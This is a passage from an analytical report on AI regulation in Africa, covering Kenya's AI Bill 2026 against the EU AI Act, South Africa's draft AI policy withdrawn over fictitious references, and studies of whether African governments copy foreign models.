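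The Kenyan bill's clauses, which the law firm Oraro reproduces with comments in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, confirm this. The bill defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system and "puts it into service under their own name or trademark". The EU's definition uses the same phrase, with "its" instead of "their". Both texts define a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, and both exclude personal, non-professional use. The bill's definition of AI also resembles the EU's, but the EU adapted its own from the OECD, so Kenya could have taken the definition from either.

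Clause 22 of Kenya's bill, on the regulator's budget, provides for reserve funds for such matters "as the Data Commissioner may deem fit", but an AI Commissioner would head the new office. The Data Commissioner is a separate official whose post Parliament created in the Data Protection Act of 2019, so the drafters almost certainly reused a clause from that law and missed one of the names when adapting it. Oraro notes that the two posts also require the same qualifications.

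| Subject | EU AI Act (2024 text) | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Eight practices, listed in the Act | No list; the minister sets the categories by regulation and can make exceptions |
| High-risk uses | Specific uses, such as sorting job applicants | Systems used in critical sectors, including health, finance and farming |
| Human rights assessment | Public bodies and some private firms, such as lenders | Every provider or deployer of a high-risk system |
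| Effect on jobs | No separate assessment | Assessment and retraining where a system is likely to affect employment |
| General-purpose models | Separate rules | No separate rules |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) |

The most important change from the EU's AI Act is that Kenya's bill leaves out the list of bans. The EU's legislators debated each ban and wrote it into the Act, while Kenya's Parliament would leave the choice to the minister and the Commissioner, who could adopt the EU's list, write a shorter one or exempt the police. The President could dismiss the Commissioner for incompetence or misconduct on the minister's recommendation, so the Commissioner would be easier to remove than a fully independent regulator.

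Including farming could cause trouble for the government's own plans, because the first AI uses in its strategy include audio advice for farmers. Read literally, clause 25 would put that service in the same tier as software for diagnosing cancer, so it would need a risk assessment, a human rights assessment and five years of records. This conflicts with the bill's definitions, which reserve the term "high-risk" for systems that pose significant risks.

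The bill also covers the non-consensual use of a person's image or voice in harmful synthetic media, in response to concern about deepfakes before elections. iAfrica links the bill to a High Court order of 6 February 2026, made after a petitioner argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The order came only thirteen days before publication, so it probably did not prompt the drafting, but the petition shows demand in Kenya for such rules.

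### Prison terms and the committee's objections

Kenya's proposed penalties differ from the EU's in kind as well as size. A fine of 5 million shillings would mean little to Google or Microsoft, but a start-up's founder could face two years in prison for failing to assess a product's effect on jobs. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), directors who know of an offence by their company and do not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. Breaking the Commissioner's ethical guidelines would be a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, if it caused bias, discrimination or harm. Oraro calls these guidelines "non-binding", which is hard to reconcile with the offence, but considers the punishments proportionate.

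The Senate's ICT committee disagreed, objecting that the combination of heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would push local developers out of a young market (Ngugi 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Ngugi also describes a separate AI Authority and fines based on a percentage of turnover, but neither is in the published clauses. The EU Act has turnover-based fines, so Ngugi's description makes the bill look more European than it is. However, the Commissioner could impose further administrative fines under later regulations, and those could be based on turnover.

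The committee's report was due by 2 May 2026. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a record kept by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, still showed no vote in August, and Ngugi reported the rejection in October. On 4 December the committee advised the Senate not to proceed, arguing that legislation should wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The strategy had promised such a policy, and The Standard reported in September that Kenya was moving towards one (Kimaiyo, *Kenya moves towards AI policy*). The full Senate can still decide otherwise.

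Kenyan drafters added some of the heaviest burdens in the bill: a jobs assessment, high-risk status for farming, and a rights assessment that covers more users than the EU's. The EU has no jobs assessment and does not treat farming as a high-risk sector. A committee worried about start-ups could have cut these additions without giving up the risk tiers.

### The dispute over the European model

The best-known case against the European model is *AI regulation in Africa*, a June 2026 article for The Conversation by Yilma and Grace Mutung'u of Strathmore University in Nairobi. They accept that Africa needs AI laws, because some systems threaten individual rights, social cohesion or national security.

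They argue that governments are not enforcing their existing digital laws. Many countries with data protection statutes have no oversight body or an underfunded one, and some governments have not set up or funded the institutions promised in their AI strategies. New AI laws would therefore risk being merely aspirational. This premise holds only partly for Kenya and Ethiopia, since Kenya has a working data protection office.

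Kenya's and Ethiopia's drafters followed the EU's risk-based approach, as earlier drafters had followed European texts on data protection and cybercrime. The earlier drafters rarely considered local conditions, and Yilma and Mutung'u suggest that this is "perhaps" why those earlier laws are poorly enforced. But a regulator without money would struggle to enforce an African-designed law too. To show that a law's origin affects its enforcement, a researcher would have to compare borrowed and home-grown laws in countries with similar budgets.

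Yilma and Mutung'u argue more convincingly that the EU wrote its rules for mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. In much of Africa, regulators are short of staff, data often moves through informal channels, and few people can use the rights that statutes give them. In Kenya's bill, for example, the rules on high-risk AI depend on an office that would have to review assessments, audit systems, run sandboxes and investigate complaints from its first year.

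They want governments to begin instead by finding out how companies and public services use AI, who controls the data, and who is harmed when systems fail. Until better rules exist, they think governments should seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as health care. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and a moratorium could stop such work where doctors are scarce. A moratorium would also need a definition of "high-risk", which the EU's tiers provide. But a health ministry could enforce one by not buying the systems, which takes fewer specialists than checking each system.

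The OECD's study of its 2026 Nairobi workshop defends risk-based approaches as a "pragmatic basis" for regulation, because officials can judge specific uses, such as diagnosis or biometric identification, instead of regulating AI in the abstract. Low-risk uses then need little supervision, which suits a regulator with a small staff. The OECD also says regulators should state how much risk is acceptable, because they may otherwise block useful systems out of caution.

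The phrase "European model" overstates the disagreement between the two sides. The OECD also advises governments to start from their existing laws, and thinks better enforcement may be more effective than new institutions. Neither position gives much support to Kenya's plan for a new Commissioner. The two sides disagree about whether a government can use risk tiers without importing the rest of the EU's system. It probably can, since a health regulator could sort AI products by the harm they might do and apply stricter checks to the worst without an AI act.

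Governments that rejected the EU's approach would still face other outside models. Andrew Rens points to a competing American one, in which the state deliberately leaves some issues unregulated to attract investment (Rens (2024), in *Will the European Union's AI Act have a Brussels Effect in Africa?*).

### The data protection precedent

African states have faced a similar choice before. The African Union's 2014 convention on cybersecurity, personal data and electronic transactions, known as the Malabo Convention, needed fifteen ratifications to take effect and got the fifteenth only in 2023. In the meantime, governments passed national laws that drew directly on texts from the EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation. Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy copy-paste* gives Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation as an example.

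Most African governments did not ratify the Convention, which counts against the idea that an African text will succeed because it is African. Ethiopia's draft suggests that AI law may follow the same course, as Yilma and Wodajo expect.

European-style data laws have still been of some use. Mutung'u and two colleagues studied Worldcoin, which collected biometric data from Kenyans for a digital identity system. According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary of the study, the company breached Kenya's 2019 Act several times, and the authorities had difficulty enforcing the rules, particularly on deleting data. The borrowed statute made the conduct illegal but did not give the regulator the means to stop it quickly.

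Kenya's existing law also covers part of what the AI bill was meant to add. Clause 28 of the bill refers to the Data Protection Act for the right to contest an automated decision and ask for human intervention. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* proposes regulating more of AI through updated data laws, which would also protect the people who label data for AI companies.

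The spread of data protection laws is a poor guide to how fast AI laws will spread, because the incentives differ. The EU's data protection regulation restricts transfers of personal data to countries without comparable protection, so an African government with a growing outsourcing industry had a commercial reason to match it. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule. A Kenyan company that sells a high-risk system in Europe must comply with the Act and undergo the European checks whether or not Kenya passes a matching law.

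### A model that the EU is revising

In November 2025 the European Commission began revising the AI Act by proposing to delay the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Its reasons included the cost to companies and the lack of finished technical standards.

There is no sign that the EU's proposed revision has altered any of the African drafts. Morocco's Bill No. 396 is nearly a year older than the proposal. Kenya's bill came out three months after the proposal but has no staggered dates for high-risk duties, so companies would have had less time to prepare than the EU was planning to give its own companies. The Kenyan committee's complaint about compliance costs resembles the Commission's, but the reasons Ngugi reports concern Kenyan developers, not events in Brussels. In Ethiopia, the Institute was still finalising its draft in 2025 and could have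 taken the proposal into account.

Kenya's bill would allow later changes in EU rules to influence Kenyan law. The Commissioner would update the risk criteria "having regard to international standards", and the minister would review the whole law every three years against international best practice.

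## South Africa: the draft policy withdrawn in 2026

South Africa planned to adopt a national AI policy before any AI law, the order Kenya's Senate committee wants, but it still has neither. On 10 April 2026 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft policy for comment. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained academic articles that do not exist. South Africa had earlier led the work on Smart Africa's 2021 Blueprint.

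### From discussion document to draft

The department began in April 2024 with a government summit and a discussion document on AI. *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (Pretorius, Ongeso and Valodia, 2024) reported that some readers found the document full of errors and unfinished thoughts. Critics also objected that it ignored the government's own draft policy on data and cloud computing.

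The department then released a policy framework, which it presented as the first step towards a full policy. McLeod (2024), in *South Africa publishes national AI policy framework*, reported its release in mid-August, while the law firm Michalsons dates formal publication to 16 October. The department probably circulated the text for comment in August and issued it officially two months later.

The framework drew 32 submissions. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) has 67 references, 28 of which are comments on the framework. The commenters included Microsoft, Huawei, the state power company Eskom, the banking and insurance associations, the data protection regulator and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law. Unlike the governments of Rwanda and Kenya, the department credited no donor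 or consultancy with drafting. It described its method as desk research, comparison with "international best practices", a working group and consultation across government.

### Seven new bodies

| Proposed body | Task | Model or open question |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress | Degree of independence undecided |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness | Degree of independence undecided |
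| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit and certify AI systems | Elsewhere in the draft, an "AI Regulatory Council" |
| AI Ombudsperson | Hear challenges to automated decisions | None named |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate victims when liability is unclear | South Africa's Road Accident Fund |
| National AI Safety Institute | Develop safety guidelines | Similar institutes abroad |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track how efficiently public services run | None named |

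The department gave no cost estimate for any of these and planned to seek funding in 2026/27. Existing regulators would keep responsibility for areas such as privacy, telecoms and competition, and would meet in a new forum. A bank that used AI to decide on loans might therefore have had to deal with the financial regulators, the privacy regulator, the new Authority and the Ombudsperson.

The Superfund is the most original proposal. When nobody can establish who is responsible for harm caused by an AI system, the victim would claim from a common fund, much as South Africans injured on the roads do. But the department did not explain who would pay into it.

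### Risk levels without a list of uses

The department planned to sort AI systems by potential harm and acknowledged "some inspiration" from the EU AI Act. It would first publish draft rules on "unacceptable risks", then put rules for high-risk uses into force, and later deal with medium and low risks. Its examples of sensitive uses included credit scoring, policing, health care, water systems and power grids. It did not define high risk or name a use that it would ban.

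The draft also did not settle on an approach. Several passages marked "OPTION" variously favour broad principles, "guardrails", a "Just AI" approach aimed at inequality, and licences for high-risk systems. The department said it had deliberately left wording open so that industry and experts could help fill it in. That is a reasonable way to start a consultation, but it gave companies few rules to comment on.

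### Sovereignty, with a contrary view

The department recommended partnerships with foreign cloud providers for computing, partly to reduce the load on South Africa's electricity supply. Directly below, it printed "a contrary view" that relying on foreign infrastructure puts sensitive data at risk and that the country should build its own. The department also wanted plans to reduce dependence on American and Chinese hardware. Three other African governments have made similar admissions about American technology companies, according to iAfrica.

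The draft's firmer measures would have required foreign AI providers to meet local accountability standards and entitled South Africans working for them to fair pay and psychological care. Kenya's strategy, by contrast, has no project on the pay or conditions of the people who label data.

The department contradicted itself on personal data. It promised to protect citizens' data and prevent a repeat of "colonial-era data extraction", but in a passage on start-ups it wrote that local personal data "must be treated as a public good", which is hard to reconcile with the country's privacy law.

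### Models named and unnamed

The department wrote that global trends "slightly influence" the policy, but it named more than a dozen outside models. It said it had considered the African Union's continental strategy, Smart Africa's Blueprint, the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) saw the draft as a response to the African Union's call for national policies. The department also wanted to benchmark South Africa against the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. It pointed to the EU's data protection regulation and Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, as models for regulation. For start-ups, it preferred Singapore's accelerators and Canada's Strategic Innovation Fund.

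The OECD's influence on the draft is certain in one place, where the department quoted most of the OECD's principle on human rights and democratic values. Egypt's Council had left the same commitments out of its Charter.

Seven of the draft's fourteen "building blocks" closely match, without credit, the themes that researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center used in 2020 to sort AI principles from around the world. They include "professional responsibility" and "human control of technology", which are unusual headings for a national policy. The department said it had expanded the pillars of its 2024 framework, so the overlap may come from that framework.

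The draft also lists six principles of responsible AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's own principles have the same six names in the same order. The list may have come from the company's South African arm, which had commented on the framework. But the list is common online, so an official could equally have found it there, or a chatbot could have supplied it.

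### Six sources that did not exist

On 25 April 2026 the South African news site News24 reported that it had checked the 67 references at the end of the draft and found at least six to be fictitious. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) gives five of them:

| Supposed subject of the article | Journal cited | What News24 found |
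|---|---|---|
| Challenges of regulating AI in South Africa | *AI Policy Journal* | No sign that the journal exists |
| Legal frameworks for AI in South Africa | *South African Journal of Philosophy* | Managing editor: no such article |
| Digital rights and AI governance in Africa | *Journal of African Law* | Not in the issue cited |
| AI and ethics in emerging economies | *AI & Society* | Editor-in-chief could not locate it |
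| AI and social justice in South Africa | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | Managing editor: no such article |

Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three references and also concluded that they were made up. News24 could not establish how many references were made up in total. DLA Piper put the figure at 10% or more of the academic references.

The department at first called the problem "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance or integrity. Malatsi disagreed the next day, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the draft's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

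### Who used the software?

Nobody has publicly identified the tool or the person who used it. News24 asked the department whether it had used AI to write the text, the citations or both, but the department did not answer that question in the reply News24 reported. Malatsi promised to discipline those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance". At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department said it had traced where the false references may have entered the process and had suspended two officials, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

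The suspension of two officials suggests that the department's own staff generated the list, but the two may only have failed to check it. Daily Maverick (2026), citing News24, blamed "researchers" who relied too heavily on AI tools, which could mean officials or outsiders. There is no public evidence that a consultant was involved. Dirk Brand, a legal consultant who lectures at Stellenbosch, told Currency in *SA's AI policy needs a reboot* that he suspected somebody had tried to finish the document with a language model and had not checked the result.

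The text contains a few weak signs that software did more than supply references. Many sections both list measures and summarize them in prose, sometimes in strange English. For example, the Safety Institute would advance "the science of AI safety" in the list but "establish the art of AI safety" in the summary. Paraphrasing software often makes this kind of substitution, but a hurried official could also have made it.

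Other African texts also have uncredited sources. Smart Africa's Blueprint, for example, repeats definitions from a European Commission survey. But that survey is public, so anyone can compare the two. Only the user's saved conversations would show what a chatbot contributed, and the department has not published any.

This also weakens citations as evidence of borrowing, because a language model can list plausible titles that no drafter has looked at. The entries for the European Commission's 2020 white paper and the OECD Principles give only the organisations' home pages. Both documents are real, but their inclusion is poor evidence that South African officials had read them.

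### How the checks failed

The draft went through the department, a cross-government committee process and the Cabinet, which approved it on 25 March. The Next Web points out that nobody verified the references at any stage. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi later said his office had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. But he also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026).

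Ministers can't be expected to look up journal articles, so the department should have checked the references. This would not have been difficult, since the list has 39 entries without the 28 submissions, and News24 settled three of its five published cases by asking the journals' editors. South Africa also has more researchers to call on than most African countries, and several institutions that had commented on the framework could have done the checking.

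Besides the faulty references, the draft has an error in the timetable at the front, which gives 2025/26 as the year for finalising the policy. That financial year had ended ten days before the draft was published. The error suggests that nobody read the whole document carefully before its release.

This kind of failure also happens outside Africa. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents.

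### Did the false sources affect the proposals?

The five references that News24 published appear only in the list at the end of the draft. None of the draft's 24 footnotes cites them, and deleting them would not change any of the proposed institutions, risk levels or measures. In this narrow sense, the department's first answer was right.

News24 reviewed the draft policy's bibliography, but one footnote cites a 2008 article on the "Futures Triangle" that is missing from it. The department based its whole analysis on this planning method, which sorts influences into the push of the present, the pull of the future and the weight of the past. The method is real, and the bibliography includes a 2023 article about it by the same author, but the department had not matched its footnotes to its bibliography.

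The false titles would also have led a reader skimming the bibliography to think that the proposals rested on more African scholarship than they did. All five concern AI law, ethics or rights in Africa or in emerging economies. The academic works in the footnotes mostly explain what machine learning is, and include papers on Nepal's stock market and on heart scans. The department had received submissions from local experts, including the Academy of Science of South Africa and the Centre for AI Research, but it did not show in footnotes which proposals came from them.

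Fourie expected the doubts to spread from the references to the whole document. They are hard to dispel while the department has not said how much of the text was generated by software. Brand still thought the policy process was worth saving. TechCentral's *The AI policy that AI broke* described a chance to write a policy based more on practical experience and less on theory. It also reported that Khusela Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, advised redrafting the text "without using ChatGPT this time".

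### The redraft

The Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June, and a notice in the Government Gazette on 12 June made it formal, ITWeb reported. By then the original deadline for comments had passed.

The department's recovery plan has three parts: a panel of outside experts, internal controls on the use of AI, and a new timetable. The panel's unpaid members were to review the policy by theme in July and give a final opinion in October, before the Cabinet considered the text in November or December. Public comment would open in January 2027, according to The Citizen. The panel provides the expert review that the first draft lacked, but the department has not said publicly whether panel members or officials will check the sources.

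The timetable has already slipped. In September Malatsi promised to put the new draft before the Cabinet by the end of March 2027. An official has since said the public will not see it until the Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026). Before the withdrawal, ITWeb expected the government to start implementing the policy in 2027/28. If the department again allows sixty days for comments, it could still start in that financial year, but it would have to finish the policy much faster than it wrote the first draft.

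## Do African governments copy? What comparative studies find

African governments do borrow from abroad. Egypt's National Council for AI reused whole sentences from the OECD and UNESCO, and the drafters of Kenya's AI bill took definitions from the EU. Critics go further, arguing that governments copy foreign rules without asking whether they suit the country. Comparative studies give this charge only weak support, mainly because most of them sort documents by theme, and two strategies can share a theme for reasons other than copying. Several of the studies are in a set of six articles in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, which Yilma and Wodajo introduced after a workshop in Zurich in June 2025.

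### The charge of mimicry

*Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (Effoduh, 2026) makes the fullest case that African governments copy foreign models. It examines the African Union's strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria through decolonial theory, the study of colonial hierarchies that survive in today's law, technology and scholarship. Effoduh finds "normative mimicry", in which governments adopt foreign models with little adaptation to local legal traditions or ways of knowing.

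The argument is roughly that African texts reuse foreign concepts, which governments adopt because the sources have authority or money, although nobody has shown that the concepts work in Africa. On this view, the concepts assume regulators, markets and ideas of the person that many African countries don't have. The resulting rules fit badly, and African officials lose the chance to define the problem themselves.

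There is strong evidence that African governments reuse concepts from elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about their motives, because drafters seldom explain their wording in published texts. An official might adopt a European definition out of deference or after weighing alternatives, and the resulting text would be the same. Evidence on whether borrowed rules suit local conditions is mixed, as the record of European-style data protection laws shows.

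Some critics also get the chronology wrong. Nkwo and Adamu (2024), in *AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa*, wrote that African approaches to AI ethics tend to follow the EU AI Act, citing Mauritius as one example. Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, before the European Commission proposed the Act.

Nigeria, one of Effoduh's cases, has also produced bills that do not follow the European model closely. In December 2024, four AI bills passed their second reading together in its House of Representatives, according to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. One of the four lists ethical principles and requires risk assessments but has no tiers of risk, which Okolo and Raji consider a weakness. They also note that the African Union's strategy shares some wording with the EU AI Act but, instead of using the EU's tiers, divides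 risks into four categories: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. They link the environmental category to the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil.

Many African states rely on donors and consultants for technology policy, and few have enough specialists to question the advice, which could lead them to copy foreign AI policies. Copying becomes more likely when drafters treat AI as wholly new, because they then overlook the rules on data, automation and public purchasing that officials already know how to apply. A consultant with experience of foreign AI strategies is more likely to propose another strategy than a small change to a purchasing rule.

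### North Africa, Ubuntu and the missing people

In *AI governance in North Africa*, Ogoh, Eke and Stahl (2026) analysed policy documents by theme and asked how each country's institutions, economy and society affect its ability to develop AI. They covered Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia, and the abstract also includes Sudan. They found that Egypt was well ahead, that Morocco and Sudan had no formal strategies, and that there was little coordination across the region.

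According to the abstract of their study, many national efforts reflect the African Union's hopes for ethical and inclusive growth. In their editorial, Yilma and Wodajo conclude from the same study that the region is aligning with Europe and North America rather than with the AU's Africa-centred approach. Both can be true, since a government can share the AU's aims and still organise its rules along European lines. Yilma and Wodajo ask whether emulation explains the pattern, but a thematic reading can't answer that without drafters' own accounts.

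According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary, an article by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu and calls for serious engagement with African ideas about personhood, relationships and the environment. She also faults research that attacks Western economic policy while still reasoning in Western terms. In a 2025 interview with The Republic, a Nigerian magazine, she objected to talk of technology that "does things" in Africa without the agency of African people.

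A policy uses "Ubuntu" superficially if deleting the word would change none of its measures. This is probably true of the AU's strategy, because none of its fifteen action areas seems to depend on the concept. Nyabola is more favorable and thinks the strategy points in the right ethical direction. Yilma, in a separate article, questions two assumptions common in writing on AI ethics, that Ubuntu is shared across the whole continent and that it is clear enough to serve as a framework. If drafters can't say what Ubuntu requires of a hospital or a bank, citing it is as symbolic as citing "trustworthy AI".

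Mujib Jimoh argues that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights could be an African source of rules on fair AI, because states that have joined it already have duties of equality and non-discrimination. The Charter is binding and has a commission to promote and protect its rights, although Jimoh acknowledges enforcement problems.

Ndaka (2024) compared the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, which were public at the time. Using feminist studies of science and technology, Ndaka asked which people and institutions the strategies include or leave out as future investors, designers and governors of AI. This approach examines whose interests a text serves rather than where it came from. A government could write its entire strategy itself and still leave out farmers, women or people who label data.

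### What a count of 74 strategies can show

The largest study suggests that AI strategies resemble one another worldwide. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) examined 74 English-language national strategies and the regional strategies of the AU, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They recorded which goals, approaches and principles appeared in each document.

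| Element | National strategies with it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

African national AI strategies matched the African Union (AU) strategy more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic strategies matched their regional texts. Only two goals in the African national strategies were missing from the AU's. Faveri and Bhasin call the AU's strategy an effective "template" and suggest that governments with little policy capacity drew on it heavily.

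The dates do not support that explanation for many of the countries. Eight of the seventeen on the OECD's list had a strategy by the end of 2023, before the AU had begun its consultations. The AU's drafters may instead have learned from national strategies, or both may have followed the same earlier texts. Faveri and Bhasin left out eleven strategies that were not in English, probably including some from French-speaking Africa, such as Senegal's. A category as broad as "become an AI leader" shows that governments have similar ambitions but not that they share wording. Faveri and Bhasin write that the causes of convergence need more study.

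The figures show that governments choose what to borrow. Nearly all adopted the language of ethics, but fewer than a third made human rights a goal. Egypt's Council made a similar choice in its Charter, keeping the parts that constrained the government least.

### Learning, ordinary borrowing and national choices

Convergence can come from learning as well as mimicry. Faveri and Bhasin present their findings as useful for "lesson-drawing", in which officials study the experience of countries that acted earlier. This is sensible advice, but few AI strategies have results to learn from yet, so learning is a more plausible explanation for narrower choices, such as how to run a regulatory sandbox, than for whole strategies.

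Another reply is that all states borrow. The EU adapted its definition of AI from the OECD, and Faveri and Bhasin think that early strategies from Canada, China and Finland shaped the language of later ones everywhere, so borrowing alone is not a sign of weakness. This only partly answers Effoduh's argument, which is about unequal power. *TWAILing AI Governance*, an essay Effoduh co-wrote and TWAILR published, argues more broadly that international law sustains global hierarchies and leaves poorer countries little say over AI rules. Canadian officials who borrow from the EU can expect it to read their proposals too. African officials have less reason to expect that, although Egypt contributed to the OECD and UNESCO texts before adapting them.

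Differences between national policies are the best evidence against simple copying. Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, a researcher at University College Dublin, compared how Rwanda and Ghana made their AI policies. According to Techpoint Africa, he found the process more political than technical. Rwanda, influenced by the memory of the 1994 genocide, sees control of data as a way to prevent future threats. Ghana sees AI as a way to attract investors. Rwanda was selective about its foreign partners, while Ghana was more welcoming.

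Both countries worked with GIZ and The Future Society and drafted their policies in similar ways, but the policies have different aims. This suggests that the two organizations did not simply supply a template.

Other comparisons also find variety. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) rated the AI strategies or frameworks of thirteen African countries, all of them "high" for emphasis on development. They judged four to be enthusiastic in tone, seven to be focused on AI as a tool, and two, those of Morocco and South Africa, to be cautious. These ratings are subjective, but one would expect governments with similar economic problems to emphasise development. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026) distinguishes strategies built around state security, innovation, rights or development,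 and links regional patterns to each region's political economy.

### Who took part, and who knows

Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, thinks the origin of a text matters less than who helped to make it. She told Techpoint Africa that African policymakers are "not quite copying", but that staff of German or French agencies join the process and bring their countries' ideas, interests and experience. On her account, looking for copied sentences will miss much of this influence. Kenya fits her description well, since GIZ had four seats in the working group and the strategy reused few European rules.

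Shilongo objects that African citizens and researchers have no comparable access. She and her colleagues tried several times to work with the AU and got no acknowledgement. She considers a one-month consultation too short and says that the EU allows up to six months and accepts comments from people outside Europe. Kimumwe, writing for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, argues that governments often draft without meaningful consultation and tend to replicate models from richer countries.

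Participation would not settle where the rules come from, since a well-consulted public might still choose European ones. But it would remove much of the objection, because citizens would have made the choice. Effoduh also calls for "participatory legitimacy", so the two critics agree more than their emphasis suggests. The Africa Public Interest AI Council now exists for this purpose and will advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership, Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*. It is separate from Smart Africa's Africa AI Council.

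There is little evidence on how many people know about national AI strategies. Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, asked people in five countries whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy. Of the respondents, 69% were unsure, 17% said no and 14% said yes.

The researchers collected 156 responses online over about two months, mostly through university networks, so these figures do not describe the African public. Ghana supplied 57.8% of the responses, Rwanda 17.5%, Namibia 15.6%, Kenya 5.2% and Zambia 3.9%, which means the Kenyan and Zambian results come from fewer than ten people each. Nearly two-thirds of respondents were men, and the largest age group was 18 to 24. People with internet access and university contacts probably know more about AI policy than most people in their countries, so awareness in the general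 population could well be lower.

Many respondents also had good reason to be unsure. Ghana's Cabinet approved a strategy only after the survey, so a Ghanaian who answered "no" in 2025 was arguably right. A random sample in a country with an approved and published strategy, such as Rwanda or Kenya, would better measure public reach. Still, if students and university staff don't know whether a policy exists, few of them can have helped write it.

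Aryee and colleagues also found that respondents broadly agreed that AI rules should fit Africa's social and economic conditions. Only 10% were highly confident that existing policies considered vulnerable groups. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the study, although none of these answers obviously favours the company.

### Influence through texts and through infrastructure

The influence of European donors and UN agencies is relatively easy to trace because they work largely through documents. Companies and governments that supply money, networks or data centres can change what a country does with AI without altering its AI strategy.

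| Source of influence | Traces in African texts | Influence outside the texts |
|---|---|---|
| American technology firms | Seat for Microsoft in Kenya's working group; reported help with Nigeria's strategy | Cloud computing, chips, funding and expertise |
| US government | Few | Finance for networks; links between governments and American firms |
| China | Comments by Huawei on South Africa's framework | Infrastructure; reported diplomatic pressure |
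| Gulf states | Chapters on Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in Mauritania's strategy | Data centres and investment |
| Foundations | Gates Foundation support for the Kigali declaration | Grants to institutions and for research and journalism |
| Advisory institutes | The Future Society in Rwanda and Ghana; the Tony Blair Institute in Kenya | Advice to officials and training |

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Pushing Back from Big Tech*, reported for the news site Rest of World that Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa all admit in their drafts that they rely too heavily on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. According to iAfrica's summary, advisers to these governments said that most African countries depend on American companies for computing power, funding and expertise.

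Pan African Review reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's AI strategy. Okolo (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, says that Meta steers policy discussions towards its open-weight models, which others can download and run, and away from the harms of its social media platforms. She also accuses large technology companies of pressing governments to weaken data privacy rules.

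Nigeria's draft AI strategy identifies dependence on American companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, so those companies evidently did not control the whole text. But a general warning harms them less than a specific duty, such as a limit on moving data abroad. The best sign of their influence would be a duty that disappeared between drafts. Pan African Review describes such a case in Brazil, where lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led the government to remove content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category of its AI bill. Comparing successive drafts of Nigeria's strategy could show whether something similar happened there.

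An Oxford Law Blogs post (2026) argues more generally that companies gain this access because most African strategies base their plans for governing AI on "development", a concept that gives officials no way to decide which systems need strict rules. Companies can then supply the missing criteria and "co-author the frameworks that govern them". The argument fits strategies better than bills. Kenya's bill, for example, defines high-risk systems without using development as a test.

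A ministry that runs its services on a foreign cloud accepts the provider's terms on data storage, security and permitted uses, whatever is in the national strategy. These cloud contracts are often less public than strategies. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) investigates the Kenyan government's undisclosed arrangements with technology firms.

The US government promotes its companies directly. *America's big tech bet on Africa* (African Business, 2026) describes a programme that linked African governments with Microsoft, Cisco, Meta, Google and Starlink. The programme also led to a preliminary commitment of $100 million from the US Export-Import Bank for the mobile operator Africell to expand its wireless coverage in Angola. Angola has no published AI strategy to check for borrowed wording, but the financing still influences whose equipment and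 services Angolans use.
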